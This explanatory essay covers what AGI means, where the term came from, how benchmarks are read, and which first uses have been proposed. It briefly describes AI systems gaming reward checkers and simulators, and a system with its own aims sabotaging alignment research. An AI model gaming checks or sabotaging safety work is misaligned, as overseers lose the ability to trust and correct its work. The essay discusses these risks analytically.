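# The most promising first uses of artificial general intelligence, and how to judge them

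## What "general" means for an AI system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Definitions differ on how well it must do them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when it will arrive to people forecasting different concepts. The term started on the fringe of computer science in the 1990s. By September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia had both said publicly that AGI was here without defining it, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

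People who build general-purpose learning systems have long argued about whether to apply them first to games, mathematics, medicine or office work. A *first use* is a field or task that someone proposes as an early application of such a system. Judging these proposals requires a few terms, most of them simple, though people use several of them in more than one sense.

### A language model and a protein predictor

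A general-purpose system is one that people use for many unrelated tasks without rebuilding it for each one, while a specialised system does the one kind of task its builders trained it for.

The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are general-purpose. The same model can draft a letter, translate it, find the bug in a program and explain a tax rule, and the user switches between these tasks by typing a different request. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a narrow system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids and cannot do these other tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts it as superhuman at predicting protein shapes, more accurate than the most capable scientists.

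In practice, a general system differs from a narrow one in how much extra training a new task requires. Before 2020, the usual way to teach a language model a new task was to train it further on thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of labelled examples of that task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), without this further training. GPT-3 received each task as an instruction in plain language, sometimes followed by worked examples, typically between 10 and 100. On a set of trivia questions, it got 64.3% right from the instruction alone and 71.2% with examples. The second score matched or beat those of models trained specifically to answer such questions from memory.

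Generality comes in degrees, and how general a system looks depends partly on how far apart the observer thinks its tasks are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by over 100 independent experts, lists AlphaFold 3, a later version of AlphaFold, among general-purpose systems because researchers can adapt models of this type to other tasks, such as predicting where a small molecule will bind to a protein. That is a fair use of the term within structural biology. Outside that field, these look like closely related tasks in one subject, so AlphaFold is still a good example of a specialised system.

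### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating factories, or a military production system that ran itself, would set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", hold general knowledge and can think with it, and could take over from a human mind at almost any stage of "industrial or military operations". He required neither consciousness nor a design modelled on the brain. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle, so the first definition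 of AGI arrived with a list of uses already attached. (When Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote the definition, the words "industrial or military" have dropped out.)

The phrase spread from a different source. In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the researcher Ben Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to broadly capable AI. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Goertzel dates the exchange to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, say 2001. Their book, Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial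 general intelligence* (2007), presents the term as a name for a body of work that had none.

Goertzel chose "artificial general intelligence" over "strong AI", the phrase the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. One reason was that the opposite of "strong AI" is "weak AI", an odd name for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion. Another was that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. The new term also echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel conceded that "general" was still a problem, since any real system will handle some kinds of task better than others.

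In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes the term "artificial general intelligence" as a reaction by researchers who thought their field had put too much effort into single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard it as a pejorative. She says it divided people into those doing the real work and those wasting their time, even though many of the "narrow" projects later contributed to general progress.

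### Breadth and level are separate dimensions

The term "artificial general intelligence" combines two measures. *General* refers to breadth, or how many kinds of task a system can take on. *Intelligence*, as most people use it here, refers to level, or how well the system does them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls these versatility and proficiency.

A system can be highly skilled but narrow, or general but not very skilled. George Musser, writing for Scientific American in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3, when given worked examples, added two-digit numbers correctly every time, but got only 80.2% of three-digit sums right, about a quarter of four-digit sums and about a tenth of five-digit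 sums. A calculator that costs a few dollars gets them all right, but it only does arithmetic, whereas GPT-3 could also unscramble words, answer questions about a story and learn an invented word from one definition.

AlphaFold belongs with the calculator, high and narrow. A grid by Google DeepMind researchers, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, puts it at the highest of six levels, as "Superhuman Narrow AI". (The same grid puts calculator software at Level 0, the lowest, because that level is for things that are not AI at all, however good their sums.)

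Much of the disagreement over AGI comes from conflating the two dimensions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now say "AGI" and mean superintelligence, or consciousness. He emphasizes breadth, and on that basis he and Peter Norvig argued as early as 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, is unimpressed by breadth that a system acquires by consuming the whole internet, and expects a truly intelligent machine to learn far more from far less. They could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system counts as AGI. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence doesn't exist, in machines or in people, because different problems call for abilities that can work against each other. That is a serious objection to treating generality as a single property that a system has or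 lacks, but a much weaker one to the modest claim that one system can do more kinds of task than another.

### How developers train these systems

Training has two main stages. In the first, *pre-training*, a language model works through an enormous body of material, mostly text from the internet. At each point it predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the correct word more likely next time. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

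In one sense a language model is as specialised as a chess program, because it practises a single task, continuing text. Agüera y Arcas argues that this task can still produce a general system, because doing it well takes much more than grammar. Finishing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" takes geography, and finishing a worked sum takes arithmetic. Musser notes that a person with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess, whereas a language model's linguistic abilities are not clearly separate from its other abilities.

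In the second stage, *post-training*, developers turn this raw predictor into something useful. An important tool is *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Sometimes the reward comes from people's preferences, but for mathematics and programming a computer can often do the scoring. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks whether each final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers also train so-called reasoning systems to write out intermediate steps before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, whereas earlier ones came mostly from making models bigger.

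This second stage matters for first uses because developers can generate almost unlimited practice when answers can be checked quickly, cheaply and reliably (high *verifiability*), but not when checking takes a panel of experts or a five-year trial. Mineault and Griffiths (2026) argue more broadly in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that progress concentrates in abilities with plenty of training data and good measures of success, and stalls where these are limited.

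An *agent* is, roughly, a model that acts as well as answers. Given a goal, it picks an action, such as searching the web or running a piece of code. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then picks another, until the job is done or something stops it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) documents the lack of an agreed definition. OpenAI defines agents by the result, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them by who controls the work, which means the model directs its own process and use of tools. A program that makes one web search and a program that works unattended for a day can both pass as agents, so a claim about what "agents" can do means little unless the reader knows which actions they could take and how long they ran without help.

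### Reading a test result

Researchers compare systems using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. By the end of 2025, leading models had passed 90% on a well-known collection of undergraduate-level exam questions. A benchmark on which all the leading models score that high is *saturated*, meaning it no longer separates them. A high score can also overstate a system's ability. If the questions were in the training data, the model may be recalling answers, and Mitchell warns that a machine that does well on an exam will not necessarily do what a person with the same result could.

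Scores also depend on the *harness* (often called "scaffolding"), the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes or memory and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the system gets no instructions and has to work out the goal for itself. The AGI Society reports that the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

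Burnell and colleagues favour scoring the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will deploy. They admit this is awkward, a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A test of historical memory, for example, becomes a test of searching if the system has a search engine. When comparing models, the remedy is to hold the harness constant, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard does across nine benchmarks, but someone deciding whether to use a product needs results from the harness it ships with.

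Calling a score "human-level" requires a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. The choice of group can determine whether a system counts as human-level. Beating the median adult on tax law questions, for example, doesn't show that a system can do a tax adviser's job.

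Finally, nearly every system so far has an uneven, or "jagged", profile: it is far better than people at some things and worse at others. An average score hides this, so Burnell and colleagues want a separate score for each of ten mental faculties. It is also why GPT-5 could score 57% of the way to AGI under one scheme despite critical deficits in its long-term memory. Gubrud partly anticipated this unevenness in 1997, when he guessed that AI would evolve through unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence.

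### Two separate judgements

Anyone judging an announcement of AGI has to ask whether the system is general, which is a separate question from whether a proposed first use is promising.

A system can be valuable in a field without being general. AlphaFold is useful to biologists because it predicts protein structures, even though it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing letters. GPT-3 was general by the standards of its day, but its arithmetic was too unreliable for adding up an invoice.

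Much stronger systems can have the same problem in a less obvious form. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains how a model with excellent average performance can still frustrate users, because its errors are local and users cannot see where they lie. The paper cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI help substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks but worsened it on others that looked similar. An employer who knew only the average would not know which work to hand over. This is why Burnell and colleagues, who study how to measure generality, insist that their tests cannot replace a trial on the actual workflow. Breadth alone also does not bring wide economic change. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that a technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and prompt complementary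 inventions.

The two judgements share some evidence. A system that cannot plan will probably struggle with any job of many steps, so a weakness in its general profile is a reason to examine certain uses more closely. Burnell and colleagues think such links are likely for all ten of their faculties, but say the empirical work to establish them has yet to be done. The two judgements still require different investigations. A hospital choosing software to read scans needs to know about scans, errors and its own radiologists, and does not need to decide whether the software is AGI. A legislature writing a law that applies to "AGI" has to define the term, and its definition will determine which systems the law covers.

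## Which first uses have been proposed, and for what reasons

People proposed uses for general-purpose AI well before anyone had built a system that could carry them out. Some of those proposals are now old enough to check, which is helpful because the current ones come mostly from companies that sell AI.

### Early proposals and what became of them

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, in January 2014 for a reported $400 million. DeepMind advertised "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms" on its website and named simulations, e-commerce and games as the algorithms' first commercial applications, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. International Business Times reported that DeepMind had no commercial products then.

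The e-commerce project was a fashion website called KITSEE, according to Business Insider, which pieced together the details from former employees' LinkedIn profiles. Image-recognition software would handle search and recommendations, and writers would supply articles to go with the clothes. DeepMind seems to have dropped the project around the time of its sale to Google, and there is so little trace of the site online that it may never have opened. Nobody has explained why DeepMind dropped it, and Google may simply have wanted the staff for other things, so the episode is poor evidence about whether a general learner could have sold clothes.

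Games served more as a research tool than as a market. One of the early breakthroughs Google DeepMind lists is DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari games from the raw pixels and an instruction to maximise the score. DeepMind also describes simulation as part of its research. Revenue came slowly. Speech was not on the 2014 list, but by 2017 Google was putting DeepMind's speech generator, WaveNet, into its phones and speakers, as ITPro's *Google's DeepMind poised to start making money from AI* described.

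Meanwhile, researchers who called their field AGI were looking for tasks on which to compare rival designs. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed that a system learn unfamiliar video games, attend a preschool, work through the school reading curriculum, retell stories and scenes, or join a high-school class. They also proposed that a robot make coffee in a stranger's house, a test based on a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Their most advanced criterion, taken from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, was a system that could learn most paid jobs.

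The reasons for proposing preschool, video games and the coffee test had little to do with profit. Preschool requires a child to combine perception, movement, language and social skills, and psychologists already have tests for all of these. Video games range from easy to hard, and anyone can understand the score. The coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, is hard to cheat on because programming a robot in advance for every kitchen would take more work than building one that learns.

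Video games were the first task in the roadmap by Adams and colleagues at which AI succeeded. They had worried that even Pong might be too hard to start with, but in 2013 DeepMind published a system that beat people at it. The roadmap's test was broader, and included games the system's developers had never seen. After that, AI did not gain abilities in the order a child does. Language models were passing undergraduate exams without ever having stacked a block. The roadmap had deliberately left open the order in which abilities should arrive, and that caution now looks wise.

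In 1988 Raj Reddy, then president of the main American AI society, set the field a series of thirty-year challenges, which give some idea of how such proposals fare over a longer period. Mani (2021) reviewed them in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* and found that the champion chess machine had been finished within a decade, the translating telephone was mostly done, the accident-avoiding car was more than halfway there and work on self-replicating machines had barely begun. AI had made only minor discoveries in mathematics, though it has since made more significant ones. Reddy had also hoped to cut the rate of road deaths by 80 to 90%. US deaths per mile travelled fell by 51% between 1988 and 2018, partly because of airbags, seat belts and less drunk driving.

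Mani suspects that a focus on narrow, well-defined tasks held back the unfinished challenges. AI100's *SQ9. What are the most promising opportunities for AI?*, written by a 2021 expert panel based at Stanford, gives a different explanation. The panel listed dozens of promising uses, from drug discovery to medical billing. It thought that in most cases collecting suitable data and fitting the system into an organisation were bigger obstacles than the algorithms, as were worries about malpractice and compliance in health care. General systems would remove the obstacle Mani suspects, but many of those the panel described would remain.

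### An AI that makes Nobel-worthy discoveries

In 2016 the biologist Hiroaki Kitano, who runs Sony AI, proposed that the field aim to build an AI system by 2050 whose discoveries would deserve a Nobel Prize. He made the case at length in *Proposals from Visionary Council*, a set of submissions by advisers to Japan's Moonshot research programme. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* surveys the idea's believers and doubters.

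Kitano complains that instruments now produce data at enormous speed, while getting from data to ideas still depends on intuition and luck, as it did before the Industrial Revolution. Living systems may be too complicated for human minds to understand. Kitano therefore treats discovery as a search in which a machine generates hypotheses from existing knowledge, tests them, adds those that pass to its store and starts again. Some people object that there are too many possible hypotheses to search, or that great discoveries turn up where nobody expects them. Kitano answers that researchers heard the same objections about chess and shogi before computers won by searching more widely. Kitano also argues, with a government funder in mind, that the first country or company to own such a system would gain an overwhelming lead.

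The chess comparison is weaker than it looks. A chess program can play millions of games against itself at almost no cost, and each game has a clear result. Testing a hypothesis about a disease may take months of laboratory work, and the results can be misleading. Kitano's plan includes automated experiments, but automation doesn't remove the wait for cells to grow. The proposal is more persuasive in its plan to start with separate tools for analysing data or planning experiments, each of which would be useful even if the full system were never built.

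For a discovery to count, the AI has to run the whole project, from hypothesis to data analysis. Semafor's *AI may soon make Nobel-level discovery, scientists predict* (October 2025) reported that machines were helping with almost every step but that full autonomy would still require a large advance. AlphaFold, which won its creators the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, does not count because it is a specialised system that they applied to a problem they had chosen.

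### The current lists

The most detailed recent list is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Its five areas are biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", by which he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies.

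He is most confident about biology, where he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. These discoveries are often new tools for measuring or altering living things, and his favourite example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Scientists had known about the bacterial mechanism behind it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could repurpose it, which suggests that they lacked insight more than data. The same few people also tend to make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters. So a large supply of brilliant researchers might raise the rate of discovery tenfold, though not a hundredfold, because experiments take time.

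This is a good argument, but it has a hindsight problem. The connection that everyone missed for 25 years is easy to see once somebody has made it. Equally clever ideas that led nowhere do not appear in the history, so it is hard to know how much time the field spent testing them.

Amodei makes the same forecast for neuroscience, for the same reasons. He is less sure about economic development, where corruption and weak institutions matter as much as knowledge. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in poor countries, half from better economic decisions and half from new technology, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in five to ten years. Starting from the $2,000 a head he gives, 20% growth produces about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so income would approach China's level only near the end of that range. Population growth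 would lower both figures.

Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy, since it can also improve propaganda and surveillance. The uses he suggests in governance are modest compared with curing most diseases: helping judges be more consistent, and helping citizens get the public services they are entitled to. The fifth area is a question rather than a use. He asks how people will earn a living and find purpose if the other four go well, and admits that he has no clear answer.

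Google DeepMind's list is much shorter. Burnell and colleagues write that a system with all the cognitive capabilities of people would make possible "universal assistants, personalized learning, and powerful new scientific tools". They don't rank these uses or argue for them. Unlike selling clothes, the first two depend on broad abilities, because an assistant or tutor cannot know in advance what someone will ask.

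OpenAI's definition of AGI includes its preferred use, which is paid work. Its 2018 charter describes highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is close to Nilsson's old criterion, but does not specify which jobs should come first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has compared AI to the transistor, an invention that spread throughout the economy, but he also expects AI's effect on scientific progress to surpass all its other effects.

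### AI research, and safety research before it

AI research is an obvious first use for developers, because an AI that can do it can help build a better system, which then does the research better still. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons to expect this use early. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing their labour saves money even if the systems are expensive to run. Few regulations restrict it. AI companies understand the job and have years of private records of how their own staff do it. Mistakes also matter less in research, where a few excellent ideas can make up for many bad ones, than in surgery, where a surgeon has to be reliable every time.

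Amodei expects AI to help build its successors too, but thinks the effect will be smaller than many people imagine, because things other than intelligence will eventually limit progress.

The same prospect leads some people to put safety research first. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" (alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend). They reasoned that people cannot reliably supervise systems much more capable than themselves, but might be able to supervise one about as capable as a human researcher. Many copies of that system could then work out how to align its successors. OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and set a four-year deadline. When both leaders left after ten months, OpenAI dissolved the team before anyone could find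 out whether the plan worked. Leike said the group had struggled to get computing power.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops the idea in "AI for AI safety" (2025). He describes two feedback loops, one in which AI labour makes AI more capable and another in which it improves safety methods, risk estimates and the means of restraining development. The second has to keep up with the first. His hope depends on a "sweet spot", a period in which systems are capable enough to help a great deal with safety but not yet able to overpower the people using them.

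Carlsmith acknowledges that people may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, and that a system with aims of its own would have a motive to sabotage this work in particular. The period might also be short, or companies might use it for something else. Safety research is harder to check than capability research, because test scores show capability gains within days while a flaw in a safety method may stay hidden until it matters. The same AI could therefore speed up capability research more than safety research. Carlsmith's argument is a strong reason to want safety research done early, but a much weaker reason to expect AI to be good at it early.

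### Research or ordinary work

Several of these proposals assume that AI's largest benefits will come through research and discovery. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They think automating ordinary work would be worth more and would come sooner, though they accept that automating research and development alone would be very valuable, adding at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

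Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is that little of past growth came from formal research. US output per hour of work has grown about 1.9% a year since 1988. Roughly half of that came from giving workers more and better equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth left over after counting the extra inputs. By official estimates, private research contributed 0.2 points, and they add about the same for public research, which brings the total for research to around a fifth of the growth. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

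They also point out that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They estimate that a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. Even if research caused all the growth in total factor productivity, which they doubt, its effect would be only half that of labour.

These figures describe small changes in an economy whose researchers are all human, and they may be a poor guide to what happens when the number of researchers rises a thousandfold. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, points out that many of the limits on research are human limits. A scientist takes decades to train, can hold only a few things in mind at once and manages a few hours of hard thinking a day. AI would remove those limits, so the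 historical share could understate what AI would do.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that automation would reach much of the workforce before it fully took over research. They took 14 tasks that make up the job of a medical scientist and judged that only six need nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Only one of the five most important tasks is among those six. The other four involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing studies. An AI that could do the whole job, they argue, could already do most other people's jobs.

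That argument is strong against the idea that a fully automated biologist will arrive first. It is weaker against partial automation because, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay notes, a system that does six tasks out of 14 could still make a scientist considerably more productive. It is also weaker for AI research, which involves no tissue samples. For AI research, Erdil and Barnett argue instead that new ideas need testing and tests need computing power. If researcher effort were the only input, they think a runaway improvement in software would be about as likely as not. But inputs in most industries complement each other, so adding more of one alone helps less and less. If the inputs to AI research complemented each other as strongly as labour and equipment do in US manufacturing, the runaway improvement would stop before software became even ten times as efficient.

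They concede that nobody has a good estimate of this relationship for AI research. Writing in early 2025, they also observe that earlier automation of programming had not produced a burst of discovery, but the forum commenter objected that good coding tools were too new for organisations to have adapted to them.

The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy that gradually automates the production of both goods and ideas. Growth speeds up, but slowly, because the tasks that people still perform hold back the rest. In one version of the paper, output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. By contrast, many models in which machines can do every task produce growth of 20% a year or more, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. How much growth speeds up therefore depends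 heavily on whether people still have to do any essential tasks, and for how long.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Amodei forecasts years of biological progress, while Erdil and Barnett measure economic output. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it added to GDP, so someone could accept both forecasts. Barnett and Erdil's claim is also narrower than their title suggests. One of them explained on LessWrong that technological progress matters enormously but depends on infrastructure, tools and ordinary labour as well as research. Both sides have a commercial interest in AI. Amodei sells AI models, and Erdil and Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work.

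Ordinary work is more likely than research to earn revenue early, because companies pay for it directly, while most of the benefits of research go to people outside the company that did it. This is a reason to expect firms to underinvest in research uses, but it doesn't make those uses less valuable to society. The size of the research benefits would depend on the field, so it can't be determined from national averages for research spending.

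The table lists the proposed first uses. The last column gives the main assumption behind each proposal or, if the proposer didn't state it, the assumption the proposal seems to depend on.

| Candidate | Proposer | Claimed benefit | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, e-commerce and games | DeepMind, by 2014 | Commercial products from one general learning method | Skill at learning carries over to paying markets |
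| Games, schooling and household tasks | Adams and colleagues | A shared way to compare progress | Broad, childlike tasks are hard to pass with narrow programs |
| Nobel-worthy discovery | Kitano | A steady supply of new knowledge, some beyond human reach | Discovery is a search that machines can run and check |
| Biology and neuroscience | Amodei | 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten | Insight is scarcer than data or experiments |
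| Economic development | Amodei | Up to 20% annual growth in poor countries | Governments adopt good advice and technology spreads |
| Governance and public services | Amodei | Fairer decisions and easier access to services | Institutions use AI openly and for the public's benefit |
| Assistants and personalised learning | Burnell and colleagues | Help with almost any request or subject | One system is reliable enough across all of them |
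| Ordinary paid work | OpenAI; Erdil and Barnett | Large gains in output across the economy | AI can do whole jobs, or enough of them, at lower cost |
| AI research | *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* | Faster progress in AI and then in everything else | Computing power and experiments do not soon become the limit |
| Safety research | OpenAI's 2023 team; Carlsmith | Safety methods that keep pace with capability | People can check the work while the systems are still controllable |

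## How to judge whether AI would speed up a field

Amodei expects AI to make biology roughly ten times faster, while Erdil and Barnett expect a shortage of experiments and computing power to hold research back. Either could be right, depending on the field. To judge a particular field, it helps to ask first whether its problems suit AI, then how easily anyone can check the answers, and finally what else limits progress. Those other limits can keep a field from speeding up much even if it does well on the first two questions.

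### Does the problem suit AI?

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave three conditions for a problem to suit AI. It should have an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate, efficient simulator (or both). *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), an essay from the same company, calls problems like this "AI-shaped".

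A huge search space leaves room for AI to beat people, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the options. Chemists designing a small-molecule drug, for example, have more than 10^60 candidates. Data or a simulator lets a model learn where good solutions tend to lie. A measure of success is needed to tell better attempts from worse ones.

Protein structure prediction met all the conditions, but only after decades of preparation. A typical protein could in principle fold into about 10^300 shapes. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment. CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, provided the measure of success. In it, research groups predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet released. Griffin and colleagues add that the data were unusually clean, because journals made authors deposit their structures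 and professional curators set the standards. Few fields have anything like this, but many problems would suit AI if somebody first paid for the data.

A simulator can sometimes make up for a shortage of experimental data. Experiments on fusion plasma are scarce, but Google DeepMind's Swiss partners had built a fast, accurate simulator of a reactor, and an AI system learned to control the plasma's shape in the simulator.

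The measure of success needs as much care as the data. Google DeepMind's weather team found that a model could score well by predicting rain vaguely over a wide area. A sharp forecast that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place loses marks twice, for missing the storm where it happened and for predicting one where it didn't. The team therefore used more than 1,300 measures and tested whether the forecasts helped with practical jobs such as tracking cyclones. Griffin and colleagues also advise choosing a version of the problem that gives partial results, because a system that always fails has nothing to learn from.

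Google DeepMind also prefers "root node" problems. If science is a tree of knowledge, these are the problems near the roots, such as protein structure or quantum chemistry, whose solution would open up whole branches of further work. Kohli (2026), writing about research at the company, still gives them the most prominence. The preference reflects how much a solution would be worth, not whether AI can find one. Solving a root node problem also doesn't guarantee fast progress in the work that builds on it, as drug discovery shows.

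Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, calls the three conditions the "Hassabis Hypothesis". "Hypothesis" is a fair word, because the rule is drawn mostly from successes. The rule also comes from work with specialised systems. A general-purpose system can help in a field where no problem meets the conditions, by writing code or reading the literature. Griffin and colleagues describe a language model that extracted data from the relevant part of a collection of 200,000 papers within a day. Failing the test is evidence that AI won't solve a field's central problem soon, but weaker evidence that AI won't help.

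Choosing problems this way can also narrow the range of topics scientists study. Oettl cites an analysis of 41 million papers which found that scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. Adopters may have been more productive to begin with, but we would expect the narrowing if scientists moved towards questions that already have good data.

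### Can anyone check the answers?

Some answers, such as a finished sudoku, are much easier to check than to find. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as working it out, and a new diet takes a moment to invent but years to test. From examples like these, the AI researcher Jason Wei concludes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. The reason is that reinforcement learning requires checking each of a very large number of attempts.

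Wei gives five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: it is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: the checker can rank solutions, and doesn't just pass or fail them.

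Developers can often do without the last property, because they can average many passes and fails to get a graded score. One of Wei's examples with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, does well on problems like this.

Wei's law works well as a rule of thumb, and its mechanism is convincing, but "law" is too strong a word. Nobody has measured the proportion, and Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. Nearly all of those are easy to check because, as Wei says, a benchmark that is hard to check is unlikely to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks on which AI could have succeeded or failed.

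People can make a task more verifiable by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests for a program in advance. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, distinguishes two cases. Tests that come with a programming job let the system check its attempts at that job, whereas an answer key to old competition problems only lets it practise, and it then has to apply the skill to new problems that have no key. Anyone assessing a field should find out which kind of check is available. Kim also notes that a problem with only a weak check may break into parts with stronger ones.

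One objection to relying on checkers is that a system can learn to fool them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared rule-based checkers of mathematical answers with checkers that were AI models themselves. Some of the AI checkers improved training by more than three points on average. But the one the researchers had trained themselves was easier to exploit than the off-the-shelf ones, even though it classified answers more accurately. A checker can be right about ordinary answers but wrong about the strange ones a system finds by searching for answers the checker will accept. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the system becomes more capable, so the checker has to improve along with it.

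Simulators have the same weakness. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, warn that AI agents are especially good at finding solutions that earn the reward without achieving the real aim. They recommend using simulations to filter ideas before an experiment, not to replace it. Old records, such as patients' files, have a different limit because on their own they show what tends to go together but not what causes what.

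The other objection is that a lot of valuable work has no good checker. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) lists chemistry, health care, law, biology, business and economics among the fields where training with rule-based checks does not naturally extend. The usual workaround is to have another language model grade the answers, which brings back the problem of gaming.

Even when a machine can check every answer perfectly, people still have to decide what to ask for. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models this by splitting a job into many small decisions, some of them "novel", meaning that the AI cannot guess what the person wants. If 30% of the decisions are novel, Liang's formula puts human effort at 0.37 units per decision when none of the work can be checked automatically and 0.08 when all of it can. Liang chose the formula's constants for illustration, but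 it is plausible that good checking would save most of the human effort, and that a job twice as long would still take twice as much effort.

### What else holds the field back?

Amodei names five things that can limit progress even when intelligence is plentiful. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells take days to grow and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can now. Fourth, people impose constraints through laws, habits and institutions, some sensible and some not. Fifth, physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

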